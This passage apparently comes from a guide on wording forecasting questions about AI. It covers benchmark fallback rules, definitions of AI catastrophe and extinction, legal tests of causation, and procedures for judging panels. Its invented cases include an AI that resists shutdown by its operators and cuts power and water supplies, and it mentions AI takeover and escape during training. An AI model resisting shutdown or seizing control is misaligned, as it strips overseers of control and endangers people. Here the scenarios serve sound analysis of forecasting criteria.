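P(YES, if resolved) = *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)].

When *a* equals *b*, the formula gives *p*, so frequent voiding isn't a problem if it is equally likely whichever way the question would have resolved. With AI tests it often isn't, because organizations retire tests that models do well on. A rule that voids a question when its test disappears therefore tends to void it in cases where AI improved quickly.

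The bias can also go the other way. The Manifold market *Will an AI generate a blog post indistinguishable from Robin Hanson's writing* depends on someone running a test before 2026, and presumably voids if nobody does. Suppose AI had a 40% chance of being able to write such a post, and people would run the test half the time if it could and a tenth of the time if it couldn't. If the market voids without a test, the right price would be 0.20/0.26, or 77%. The market stood at 81%, which could mean that traders thought AI could probably write such a post, or that they expected a test only if AI was likely to pass.

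Gil describes a partial remedy from Augur, a blockchain prediction market. Traders can buy a contract that pays out if the question turns out to be invalid, which lets them insure themselves and warn others about poor wording. One drawback is that scammers profited from deliberately invalid questions on an early version of the site.

A reader can't work out *p* even from a perfect price for that contract. In the example, the price would be 26 cents, so a reader could work out that 20% of futures resolve Yes, 54% resolve No and 26% are void. Without knowing how the void futures divide, the reader can only say that the milestone's probability is between 20% and 46%. It is better to make voiding rare and to tie it to something largely unrelated to how good AI is.

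### A fallback sequence for one question

Take the question "Will an AI model score at least 90% on HLE-Diamond before January 1, 2029?" An author could combine the fallbacks in this order:

> 1. The test is the set of 1,000 questions that Artificial Analysis was using on October 27, 2026. The model answers each question once, without tools. Corrections to the answer key count, but new questions do not.
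> 2. The resolver uses the score that Artificial Analysis publishes. If it publishes no score for a model within 60 days of the model's release, the resolver may use a score from any organization independent of the developer.
> 3. A score does not count if the same model scores more than ten points lower on a private set of comparable questions.
> 4. If no model has qualified, and nobody published a score on this test during 2028 for a model released that year, the resolver uses the successor that the test's makers recommend. At least five models must have scores on both tests. The resolver fits a straight line to those scores to find the successor score equivalent to 90% on this test, and the answer is Yes if any model reached it before the deadline.
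> 5. If rule 4 applies but the makers recommend no successor, or fewer than five models have scores on both tests, three judges with no stake in the answer decide by majority whether any model available before the deadline would have scored 90% on this test.
> 6. The question is void only if the resolver cannot find three such judges.
>
> A Yes under rules 1 to 3 is final, whatever later happens to the test.

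Suppose first that Artificial Analysis retires HLE-Diamond in 2027, when the best model scores 86%, and nobody else runs it in 2028. A rule that simply voided the question if nobody ran the test would void it because AI was doing well. Under rule 4, the resolver instead uses the successor test, which five models have taken as well as HLE-Diamond.

| Model | HLE-Diamond | Successor |
|---|---|---|
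| A | 60% | 40% |
| B | 66% | 49% |
| C | 70% | 55% |
| D | 78% | 67% |
| E | 86% | 79% |

Each extra point on HLE-Diamond corresponds to 1.5 points on the successor, so 90% on the old test matches 85% on the new one. If the best model of 2028 scores 88% on the successor, the question resolves Yes. With the threshold left at 90%, the same score would have resolved it No. Real scores won't fit a line this neatly, and the line may bend near the top, but the resolver has to extend it by only four points.

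Now suppose that HLE-Diamond stays in use and its answers leak, which is a realistic danger because its questions are public. In March 2028 a model scores 94%, but it scores only 71% on 200 private questions. The standard error on the private score is about 3 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 23-point gap. Rule 3 excludes the 94% score, and the forecasting question stays open. If another model scores 92% in November and 89% on the private set, the forecasting question resolves Yes.

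Rule 3 fails if the holder of the private questions refuses to test the suspicious model, because the 94% would stand. The author could instead require every model to pass the private check before its score counts. That would prevent the false Yes, but it would also let the holder block a true Yes by doing nothing.

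## Wording questions about AI catastrophe and extinction

People who work on AI often state a "p(doom)", their estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some mean human extinction, while others include lesser outcomes. Two people could therefore answer 5% and 30% without disagreeing about what will happen. To pass the clairvoyance test, a question must specify how much harm counts, over what period, and what part AI must have played.

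### Two sets of definitions

The two main sets of definitions come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, and Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), which covers global catastrophes and their causes. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, reports that 169 forecasters took part, including 80 superforecasters.

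| | Tournament | Metaculus series |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | More than 10% of humans die within five years | The human population falls by at least 10% in five years or less |
| Extinction | The population falls below 5,000 | Near extinction only: the population falls by at least 95% within 25 years |
| AI's part | AI is the direct or proximate cause | The catastrophe results "principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)" |
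| Deadline | 2030, 2050 or 2100 | 2100 |

The tournament defines a catastrophe by the number of deaths, while Metaculus defines it by the fall in population. The world has about 8.3 billion people, and births exceed deaths by roughly 70 million a year. Suppose an AI disaster kills a billion people, spread evenly over five years, while births and other deaths continue as usual. That is 12% of humanity, which meets the tournament's threshold. But normal growth offsets 350 million of the deaths, so the population falls by only 8% and misses Metaculus' threshold. If the same billion people die within one year, the population falls by 11% and the disaster meets both thresholds.

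A five-year window can also exclude slow disasters. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's people, but *The Extinction Tournament* describes both as unlikely to qualify because they took decades. A 20% loss spread evenly over 20 years is only 5% in any five-year period. An author who wants to include such disasters can add a second threshold, such as 20% in 25 years.

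The thresholds for extinction are much further apart. A 95% fall would leave about 415 million people alive, more than the population of the United States. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, which compares forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, cites a median estimate of 4,169 individuals for the smallest population that lets a species survive, so the tournament's figure of 5,000 is a fair stand-in for extinction. The choice of threshold greatly affects the answers. The tournament's AI experts gave a median of 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 3% for extinction, while the superforecasters gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

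Metaculus also splits the subject into separate questions. Forecasters estimate the chance of a global catastrophe, then the chance that AI causes it if it happens, then the chance that an AI catastrophe kills 95% of people. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* found medians of 33%, 40% and 50%, which multiply to 6.6%. Splitting the questions separates disagreement about AI from disagreement about how fragile the world is in general, but the later questions are void unless a catastrophe happens. A question writer who copies this design should specify which catastrophe counts if there are two.

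### Loss of control without mass deaths

AI systems could permanently take control from people but leave nearly everyone alive, and neither set of definitions would cover that outcome. A reader of Hadshar's summary asked why a tournament about existential risk had left this out. Someone guessed in reply that the organizers had chosen outcomes that were easier to turn into criteria. Another reader thought the date when people lose control mattered more than the date of any catastrophe that follows.

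The institute tried to cover more in a later study. In *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, one of its researchers says that it struggled to find satisfying criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" and for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Matthews (2024) reports that the study settled on counting extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", in which the population stays under 1 million, or world GDP stays under $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A rich and populous dictatorship run by machines would count as neither. A judge in 2101 also could not wait a million years, and would have to forecast whether a collapse would last.

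In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, participants who were worried about AI put the risk on that definition at 20% by 2100, and skeptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups were much closer on a broader outcome over the next thousand years, which included major population declines and very low self-reported well-being. Their medians for that outcome were 40% and 30%. Because the second question both widened the definition of harm and lengthened the period, the figures don't show which change did more to narrow the gap.

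A milder, nearer-term loss of control is easier to define, but still difficult. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) wrote a question on "administrative disempowerment" by 2030. It resolves Yes if AI systems in any country cross one of several thresholds, such as keeping 1% of the population from their money for a year, or 5% of voting-age citizens from a national election. They note that UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over suspected financial crime. That number is more than 1% of the UK's population. If AI software had frozen the accounts for a year, and each belonged to a different person, the question would have resolved Yes even though the banks could have switched the software off at any time.

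A failed attempt to regain control is a better sign that people have lost it. Another question by McCaslin and colleagues partly tests for this by requiring that developers try to disable or destroy an AI that has sought power, but it would also count a successful shutdown. An author could instead write, "An AI system keeps operating a country's power grid, armed forces or payment system for 90 days after the government has ordered its removal and tried to enforce the order." A resolver could apply that criterion, though it would miss a takeover that the government welcomed or never noticed.

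### Three tests for causation

Most disasters have several causes, so the criteria have to specify how large a part AI must play for a disaster to count. The available tests come from law, but Wagner (2024) writes that uncertainties and ambiguities "haunt" the legal concept of causation.

Under the *but-for test*, AI caused the deaths if they would not have happened without it. The resolver has to judge what would have happened in the same world without the AI.

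Almost everything has countless but-for causes, including the birth of everyone involved, so courts use the *proximate-cause test* to look for one closely enough connected to the harm to justify holding someone responsible. They usually consider whether the harm was foreseeable and whether another person's independent act came between the cause and the harm. *Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a report on US law, discusses misuse of AI by third parties under the heading of "intervening agency".

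Under the *substantial-factor test*, AI counts as a cause of the deaths if it contributed materially to them, even if another cause would have been enough on its own. The standard example is two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either alone would have destroyed it. Neither fire passes the but-for test, although both plainly contributed.

The tournament's definition combined parts of all three. According to McCaslin and colleagues, it covered events that would not have happened, or would have been "extremely unlikely", without the "substantial involvement" of AI within the previous year.

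Three invented cases show how the tests differ. In each, a billion people die within a year of the first death.

- *The pandemic.* A small group has failed for ten years to make a dangerous virus. A chatbot solves the problem that was holding it back, and the group releases the virus 18 months later.
- *The war.* A military AI wrongly reports incoming missiles. A president has ten minutes to decide and orders a nuclear strike.
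- *The shutdown.* An AI that runs power and water supplies in many countries blocks its operators' attempts to switch it off, then cuts supplies to stop them from trying again.

| Test | Pandemic | War | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Yes, if the group would have kept failing | Yes, unless war was about to start anyway | Yes |
| Proximate cause | Arguable, because the group chose to release the virus | Probably yes, because a strike is a foreseeable response to a warning | Yes, unless nobody could have foreseen it |
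| Substantial factor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tournament | No on a strict reading, because the AI's help came too early | Yes, unless war was likely anyway | Yes |
| Metaculus ("principally") | Probably no | Arguable | Yes |

The proximate-cause test has a serious drawback for forecasting, because a resolver who followed it could rule that AI had not caused a harm that nobody foresaw. Many forecasters worry most about AI causing that kind of harm. Courts use the test to decide who should pay, and it is reasonable not to charge people for harm they couldn't have foreseen.

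Lawyers don't treat the test as mechanical either. Abungu (2026) proposes simpler rules on when a defendant owes a duty of care for harm by autonomous AI agents, but would still have courts examine proximate cause case by case. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) also uses "proximate cause", but in defining when someone else has substantially altered a developer's model. Such a change doesn't affect whether a forecasting question should count AI as involved, because an altered model is still an AI.

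The but-for test depends on what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. If the group in the pandemic case had a 10% chance of succeeding unaided, success without AI was unlikely but hardly "extremely unlikely". A strict resolver could therefore rule No under the tournament's definition, even though the chatbot had made success ten times as likely. The test will also become less selective, because by 2090 AI may be part of nearly everything armies do, and almost any war would then have gone differently without it.

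Metaculus' word "principally" avoids double counting in a series about different causes. Suppose there are ten possible catastrophes, of which four are nuclear wars without AI, three are nuclear wars that start with a faulty AI warning, and three involve only AI. The but-for test attributes seven to nuclear weapons and six to AI, so it counts three of them twice. A principal-cause test assigns each catastrophe to one cause, but someone has to decide whether the warning or the weapons mattered more. The word "deployment" leaves a gap, because an AI that escapes during training may kill people before anyone has deployed it.

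For a single question about AI, a number is clearer than any of these phrases:

> AI caused the deaths if the actions or output of an AI system, at most five years before the first death, made a disaster of this size at least five times as likely as it would otherwise have been. It does not matter whether anyone intended or could have foreseen the deaths.

The pandemic and the shutdown count under this rule. The war counts if it would otherwise have been very unlikely, but not if there was already a 50% chance of it, since AI could then at most have doubled the risk. The factor of five is arbitrary and judges would have to estimate the probabilities, but forecasters would at least know what the judges were estimating.

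### Misuse, accident and misaligned action

The three cases also differ in who wanted the harm. The pandemic is *misuse*, in which a person intends harm and AI helps. The war is an *accident*, in which the AI makes a mistake without pursuing any aim of its own. The shutdown is *misaligned action*, in which the AI pursues something its operators don't want. Some questions count all three, while others are meant to count only misaligned action.

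| Question | Misuse | Accident | Misaligned action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | Yes, if it passes the causal test | Same | Same |
| McCaslin and colleagues, 1 million deaths by 2050 | No, if the person in control intended the deaths | Yes | Yes |
| Metaculus, AI malfunction before 2032 | No | Only if the AI behaved unexpectedly and people weren't negligent | Same |
| Manifold, $1 billion or 100 deaths | Only if the AI led the planning | Yes | Yes |
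| Manifold, 1 million deaths or $100 billion before 2030 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Misuse is hard to exclude unambiguously. McCaslin and colleagues rule out deaths intended by humans who have "at least nominal control" over the AI's relevant decisions. In the pandemic case, the group controlled what it typed, but the company controlled the chatbot and intended no deaths. Whether the deaths count therefore depends on whose control matters.

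Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* resolves according to who did the planning. A disaster counts if a person tells an AI to cause it and leaves the details to the AI, but not if the AI is only a research assistant. The market's creator would also count a bomb of a new type that a chatbot had invented, but not an ordinary bomb that terrorists could have built from a manual. Under this rule the pandemic is a borderline case, since the chatbot supplied the missing idea and the group did everything else. The creator plans to resolve borderline years as N/A.

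These questions differ even more on negligence. Metaculus' malfunction questions exclude disasters caused by human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the AI. On Manifold, a trader asked about people who hadn't checked on an AI even though their contract required it, and the market's creator called that a clear Yes. If the operators in the shutdown case had skipped their inspections, the Metaculus and Manifold questions would resolve differently.

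Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause...*, which asks about at least a million deaths, has a stricter exclusion. The AI's operators must not have been able to reasonably predict its behavior, and cases where they knew of the risks and ignored them don't count. Sam Altman told Axios in September 2026 that "we are just sailing in unknown waters." A resolver could treat remarks like that as proof that a company knew the risks, and so exclude almost any misaligned AI built by a major company. The exclusion should cover only cases where the operators intended the deaths.

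The problem remains even if a question asks forecasters to name the type of disaster. Manifold's *If AGI turns out to be a disaster* lists both misaligned goals and "unintended consequences" of autonomous decisions as possible main causes, and the shutdown fits both. The market resolves according to a consensus of authoritative sources, or as N/A if there is no consensus.

### Disasters measured in deaths or dollars

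Disasters short of extinction are more likely to happen within a few years, and they leave plenty of people alive to judge the question. Most questions about them can be met by either a certain number of deaths or a certain amount of damage, which implies a monetary value for a life.

| Question | Threshold | Implied price per death |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, single incident | 100 deaths or $1 billion | $10 million |
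| McCaslin and colleagues, "warning shots" | 200 deaths or $2 billion | $10 million |
| Metaculus, larger malfunction before 2032 | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | $200 million |
| Manifold, before 2030 | 1 million deaths or $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Manifold, before 2070 | 1 million deaths or $1 trillion | $1 million |

The question resolves Yes at either a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, which works out to $100,000 per death. The damage threshold is much easier to reach, so the question is mostly about money. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would resolve it Yes. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* found this market at 32%, and a reader who noticed only the million deaths would mistake that figure for the probability of mass death. Question writers can avoid the problem by asking about deaths and damage separately.

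Dollar thresholds also need a definition of damage. A commenter on the same post noted that the release of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, had cut the value of technology companies by about $1 trillion. The market on $1 trillion of damage before 2070 doesn't explicitly exclude such losses, so read literally, it had arguably resolved already. According to the post, the creators presumably meant more direct harm. Manifold's single-incident market makes this explicit by excluding crashes that soon reverse and falls in a company's share price after its AI says something embarrassing.

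That market also requires a "single event", yet its examples include a chatbot that convinces 100 people to kill themselves. Those deaths could be spread across many towns and a whole year. McCaslin and colleagues handle this better in their question on a million deaths, which also counts "a series of related incidents within a single year".

Investigators may discover a disaster late. Suppose an AI tool recommends wrong drug doses and kills 150 patients in 2027, but researchers find the pattern only in 2030. A question with a 2027 deadline for the deaths should set a later deadline for the evidence, even though forecasters then wait longer for their scores. Estimates of the death toll may also conflict. If three agencies report 700,000, 1.1 million and 1.6 million deaths, a question with a threshold of a million needs a rule chosen in advance, such as taking the median.

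When the cause of an incident is disputed, a question's wording can favor one answer. Part of one question by McCaslin and colleagues requires 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, where later analyses "can not attribute the incident entirely to human error/malice". This wording favors Yes if investigators never agree on the cause. Another of their questions can resolve Yes after a malfunction in a country's nuclear weapons system if a current or former official blames the government's AI. No is more likely if officials keep the cause secret, though a single mistaken official could produce a Yes. The judges' instructions should say how sure judges must be, but the criteria should state which answer applies when the evidence is inconclusive.

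Some evidence may never become public. A trader on Manifold's single-incident market wondered whether ChatGPT had written the bug behind the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty software update crashed millions of computers. Outsiders can rarely tell who or what wrote a line of code. The market's creator was hesitant to blame AI if a person had reviewed and submitted the code, so the answer would depend on the company's records. If a qualifying disaster has a 30% chance of happening and a 50% chance of becoming known if it does, the right forecast for a YES resolution is 15%.

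A trader could also cause a small disaster to profit from a question about it. Metaculus discourages questions whose outcome someone could change through a harmful or illegal act if the stakes were high enough, but makes exceptions when there is a clear public interest. It also rejects questions that spread dangerous information, so a pandemic question can't describe how to build the virus, even to make the wording more precise.

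### When no judge survives

If AI kills everyone, nobody will resolve the question or collect winnings. The question can be scored only if it resolves No, which gives forecasters a reason to report probabilities lower than they believe. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who honestly answers 20% gets a penalty of 0.04 if humanity survives, while one who answers 0% gets none. In general, a forecaster who believes the probability is *p* and reports *q* has an expected penalty of (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest at *q* = 0 whenever *p* is less than 1.

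Setting the threshold at 5,000 people hardly makes an extinction question easier to score, because a few thousand scattered survivors couldn't run a website or count the world's population. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) uses that threshold on Metaculus, where 76 forecasters put the chance at 2%. Some other questions can't be scored whether or not extinction happens. One on Metaculus is about when the last human will die if an AI catastrophe causes extinction before 2300. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and if it doesn't, the question has no answer.

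One remedy is to ask about a disaster that large numbers of people would probably survive. If 10% of people died, more than seven billion would remain, but the forecasting platform might be gone. An author can declare the question void unless the platform, or a named successor, is operating a year after the disaster, but this biases the forecast downward. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and would destroy the platform half the time, the correct forecast, given that the question resolves, is 0.05/0.95, or about 5%.

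Eliezer Yudkowsky created a Manifold market on AI wiping out humanity before 2030 that resolves N/A early, around the start of 2027. Traders then get their play money back, so in the meantime they are betting on how the price will move. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reported a price of 13% for this market and 5% for a similar one without early N/A resolution. The incentive to bet No in an ordinary extinction market, where nobody would be left to collect on Yes, may explain part of the difference, but Yudkowsky's market may also attract people who share his fears. Because the early resolution doesn't depend on whether humanity survives to 2030, it can't correct the price if traders are wrong.

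Question writers can also ask about nearer events. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people about what would change their minds on extinction by 2100 and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how informative the questions were. They expected the best one, the question on a million deaths with an inadequate response, to resolve about 6% of their uncertainty about extinction, far more than any popular platform question in the comparison.

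The link between the nearer event and extinction is a matter of opinion. With very little trading, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* showed a 66% chance of the population falling below 5,000 if an AI catastrophe before 2050 meets an inadequate response, and a 4% chance if the response is adequate. A resolver could eventually check whether the nearer event happened, but nobody could confirm that 66% was right. The title of a question about the nearer event should therefore describe that event and leave out the word "extinction".

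The tournament scored its questions beyond 2030 against other people's forecasts. Under *reciprocal scoring*, participants gave their own probability and predicted what the superforecasters and experts would say, and those who predicted these answers best earned higher scores. The organizers could score these predictions within months. By contrast, only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes when the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and all 38 were short-term.

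Under reciprocal scoring, the part of the question that can be checked becomes "What median probability will this group report on October 31?", so the wording has to name the group, the date and the way of combining answers. Forecasters can score well by knowing the group, even if they know little about AI. Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small community and talk to each other a lot.

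Everyone also has to answer the same question. The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000, but its follow-up survey used only the phrase "human extinction". If some participants predict the group's answers using one definition while the group answers using the other, part of those participants' scores will reflect the difference in wording.

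## Written instructions for a panel of judges

A panel can rule on a milestone that no single test measures. But judges asked whether AGI has arrived may disagree about what AGI means, how sure they need to be, or whether a model that only its developer has used counts. Written instructions settle these points before anyone votes, and forecasters can take them into account if the author publishes them when the question opens.

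### Three existing procedures

Metaculus gives its Resolution Councils very little instruction. It asks members for the resolution that "best aligns with the question and its resolution criteria" and leaves most of the procedure to them.

The AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of volunteer AI researchers that Parallel set up in 2019, had a fuller procedure for questions that published results can't settle, such as whether AI could have passed a test that nobody ran. Anyone who wanted a ruling had to submit the request exactly as the judges would see it. Forecasters were supposed to know the same wording, so that there would be a "Single Source of Truth" about the judges' task. Parallel could add a briefing, and the members decided by majority vote without having to give reasons. Many questions in a later collection, *Long list of AI questions*, also rely on a "resolution council",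 but anyone who uses them has to find a council willing to do the work.

The Forecasting Research Institute's procedures for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey, are the most detailed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes the first three rounds, which drew forecasts from 339 experts. The institute prefers to resolve questions from published data. If the data are missing, it usually consults at least three outside experts. It resolves other questions by a vote of five specialists or a survey of LEAP's own members.

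| Instruction | Metaculus | 2019 Council | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question put to judges | The forecasting question and its criteria | One request, in the wording forecasters see | A quoted statement or survey question in some cases |
| Meaning of terms | Not stated | Left to the request | Sometimes tied to 2025 |
| Evidence | Not stated | May include a briefing | Published data first |
| Standard of proof | Not stated | Left to the request | Rarely stated |
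| Voting rule | Not stated | Majority | Majority of five, a survey, or "input" from at least three |
| Published reasons | Not stated | Not required | Not stated |

LEAP's weakest voting rule is the one that calls for "input", because it doesn't specify what happens if two of the three experts say Yes and the institute's staff disagree.

### The Riemann hypothesis and five mathematicians

One of LEAP's questions is already difficult to resolve. Forecasters gave the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems. A Yes requires "credible reports" from the Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify that AI helped substantially. Five mathematicians in the relevant field decide whether the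 help was substantial.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's AI to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Computer checks confirmed the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute responded on December 4 in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute won't award the prize until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. The institute's rules also require at least two years to pass after publication, so it can't award the prize before LEAP's 2027 deadline.

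It is unclear whether the December statement is a credible report that someone has found a solution. If it is, the five mathematicians could vote now. If the prize must also have been awarded, the 2027 part of the question will resolve No, although AI helped prove the hypothesis in 2026. The first reading is better, because LEAP's criteria mention a solution and not a prize. But a strict resolver could object that the Clay Institute hasn't yet accepted the proof. One more sentence could have prevented the problem: "A proof counts if independent experts have checked it by computer, whether or not the institute has awarded the prize."

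The panel's own instruction has a different weakness. The mathematicians vote on whether the AI-assisted part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Suppose they judge the three conditions as follows.

| Mathematician | Original | Important | Unlikely without AI | Whole statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
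| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| D | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| E | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Votes for Yes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Each condition has a four-to-one majority, but the statement as a whole fails by three to two. Under LEAP's wording, judges vote on the whole statement, so the answer would be No. An author who wants the opposite result needs to tell judges to vote on each condition separately.

The third condition also has no time limit. One mathematician might disagree with the condition because they think people would have found the same argument by 2090, while another might agree because nobody was close to finding the argument in 2026. Adding "within ten years" would make clear which comparison to make.

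### The question and the meaning of its terms

The instructions should quote the exact question judges have to answer. Otherwise, judges may answer a related question that interests them more, such as whether AI is impressive. This happens to forecasters even when they have the text in front of them. Murphy and colleagues excluded a question about AI in American classrooms from their analysis because, despite extensive vetting, forecasters had read it in opposing ways.

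The panel's question also has to match the one forecasters answered. In December 2030, LEAP will ask its members which of three scenarios, "slow", "moderate" or "rapid", best matches AI's progress. Forecasters predicted what *percentage* of members will choose each. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the original report described as the chance of a rapid-progress world. The institute later corrected the description.

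The share of the panel that a forecaster expects to choose "rapid" can differ from the forecaster's probability of rapid progress. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 30%. An honest answer to LEAP's question is therefore ten percentage points higher than the forecaster's 20%.

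Judges also need to know whether to use the meaning a term had when the author wrote the question or the meaning it has when the judges vote. The choice can reverse a ruling on whether AI can do "most economically valuable work". Suppose employers pay people to do 100 kinds of task in 2026, each worth the same amount. By 2035, AI can do 80 of them, and employers have stopped paying people for those. Another 40 kinds of paid task have appeared, of which AI can do ten. AI can then do 80% of the work people were paid to do in 2026, but only ten of the 60 kinds of task they are paid to do in 2035, or 17%.

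The 2026 meaning is better for forecasters because they can examine the standard before forecasting. Similarly, LEAP's three scenarios count a capability only if AI can provide it for no more than a 2025 professional would be paid for the same time, and typically at least as reliably as people who did the task professionally in 2025.

Fixing a meaning can also preserve a mistake. For its FrontierMath question, LEAP plans to have someone run the April 2025 version of the test if Epoch AI changes the problems. That version has so many faulty problems that even a perfect model might score below the 75% that the median expert expected AI to reach by 2030. The instructions should keep the test's content the same but let judges use corrected answers.

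### Evidence and standard of proof

The deadline for evidence should be later than the deadline for the event, as with disasters that investigators discover late. Otherwise, if a question's deadline is the end of 2029 and a developer announces in March 2030 that its model met the criteria in November 2029, judges may disagree about whether to consider the announcement.

The instructions should say when an unreleased model counts. A judge who works with an AI company may know about an in-house model that the other judges don't. Some LEAP members already skip forecasting questions because they have inside information. The simplest instruction is to ignore private knowledge, but then the panel will date a milestone by when the public could know about it, which may be months after it happened. Accepting developers' claims would avoid the delay but would let a company influence the ruling. A good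 compromise is to count an unreleased model if an evaluator independent of the developer has tested it and published the results.

The author should also specify whether judges may infer an ability that nobody has demonstrated. Parallel's council was designed partly for such cases. Its example was a program that learns the board game Othello only by playing against itself and becomes better than any person. AI could very plausibly have done this by 2019, because similar programs had mastered harder games, but nobody had bothered to build one. Without an instruction, one judge might rule No because no such program existed, and another might rule Yes because someone could easily have made one.

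Judges who agree about the evidence can still vote differently if they don't know how sure they have to be. Suppose seven judges think the chance that a system meets the criteria is 97%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 40%.

| Required confidence | Votes for Yes | Majority ruling |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 6 | Yes |
| At least 75% | 4 | Yes |
| At least 90% | 2 | No |
| At least 95% | 1 | No |

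One question in Parallel's 2019 collection, about a school mathematics test, uses the highest of these standards. It can resolve Yes if a council judges it 95% likely that a competent lab could build a model that passes. That is reasonable when nobody has demonstrated the ability, since people are easily overconfident about an experiment that never took place. But for a broad milestone such as AGI, a 95% standard could delay a Yes for years after most judges think AGI has probably arrived. A standard of 75% protects against weak evidence without requiring near certainty.

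### Unclear cases and votes

Even with a good spirit clause, such as the one for the bestseller question, a panel needs to know who decides whether it applies. If each judge decides alone, four might follow the text while three follow its purpose, and the vote would combine answers to two different questions. The panel should first vote on whether the text covers the case. If a majority thinks it doesn't, the judges should agree on the best reading and all apply it.

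Judges should also vote separately on whether to void the question. Suppose there is only one vote, and three judges favor Yes, two favor No and two want to void the question. Yes has the most votes but not a majority, and the result is unclear if the instructions don't say whether that is enough. If there is a separate vote and voiding requires five votes, the proposal to void fails and all seven judges have to choose between Yes and No. The two who wanted to void the question then decide the outcome.

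The instructions should also distinguish doubt about the facts from a flaw in the question. If the standard is 75% confidence, a judge who is 60% sure that a system qualifies should vote No rather than void the question. If judges can void a question whenever they find it difficult, they will tend to void the close cases, which most need a panel.

A voting rule should specify the number of votes required, not "a majority", so that an absence or abstention doesn't change the threshold. The instructions should also specify whether judges discuss the case before voting. Discussion can correct a factual mistake, but a confident colleague may sway judges who were right. One option is for judges to write down their answers, discuss the case once and then vote in secret.

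If judges are paid according to their votes, the instructions should also explain the payment rule. LEAP plans to reward truthful answers by comparing each member's responses with other people's, but Murphy and colleagues had not yet chosen the exact method. A badly designed method could give a judge a reason to vote with everyone else despite privately disagreeing.

### Dating a gradual milestone

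AI may improve over several years without a clear day on which it becomes AGI, so judges are likely to give different dates. Suppose a panel of seven judges meets in 2035. Six answer that AGI arrived in 2027, 2028, 2028, 2030, 2031 and 2034, and the seventh answers that it never arrived. To combine the answers, the resolver counts how many judges think AGI had arrived by the end of each year.

| By the end of | Judges who think AGI had arrived |
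|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 |
| 2028 | 3 |
| 2029 | 3 |
| 2030 | 4 |
| 2031 | 5 |
| 2034 | 6 |

The panel first reaches a simple majority of four votes in 2030, five votes in 2031, and six in 2034. A unanimity rule gives no date. A question on whether AGI would arrive before 2031 would therefore resolve Yes under a simple majority and No under a five-vote rule, with the same votes from every judge.

Other rules can give stranger results. Choosing the most common answer gives 2028, but four of the seven judges think AGI had not arrived by then. Averaging the six dates gives late 2029, a year nobody chose. Averages are also sensitive to extreme answers. If the panel met much later and the judge who answered 2034 said 2060 instead, the average would move to 2034, while the simple-majority date would still be 2030.

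The resolver has to count the judge who answered "never" as voting against every date. If the resolver instead treats that answer as an abstention, six judges remain, and three of them accept 2028. The result is then 2028 if the rule requires "at least half" and 2030 if it requires "more than half".

The judges also need to know which event to date. A developer might finish training a system in October 2029, use it privately from January 2030, release it in June and see independent tests confirm its abilities in February 2031. Metaculus normally uses the date when the criteria were met, even if conclusive evidence comes later. If the criteria require only that a capable system exists, that date is October 2029. If only the period is known, Metaculus uses its midpoint by default, so a panel that answered only "2030" would produce a date around July 1 of that year.

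An author could instead have the panel vote every January on whether AGI exists, and resolve the question to the first year in which a majority votes Yes. Forecasters would get their scores sooner, but the panel would have less evidence at each vote and more chances to be wrong. If AGI hasn't arrived and each annual vote has an independent 10% chance of a mistaken Yes, the chance of at least one mistaken Yes in five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The real figure should be lower, because the same judges would probably make similar decisions from year to year. Requiring a majority in two consecutive years would reduce the problem, and having the panel look back from a fixed date avoids it.

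### Publishing reasons

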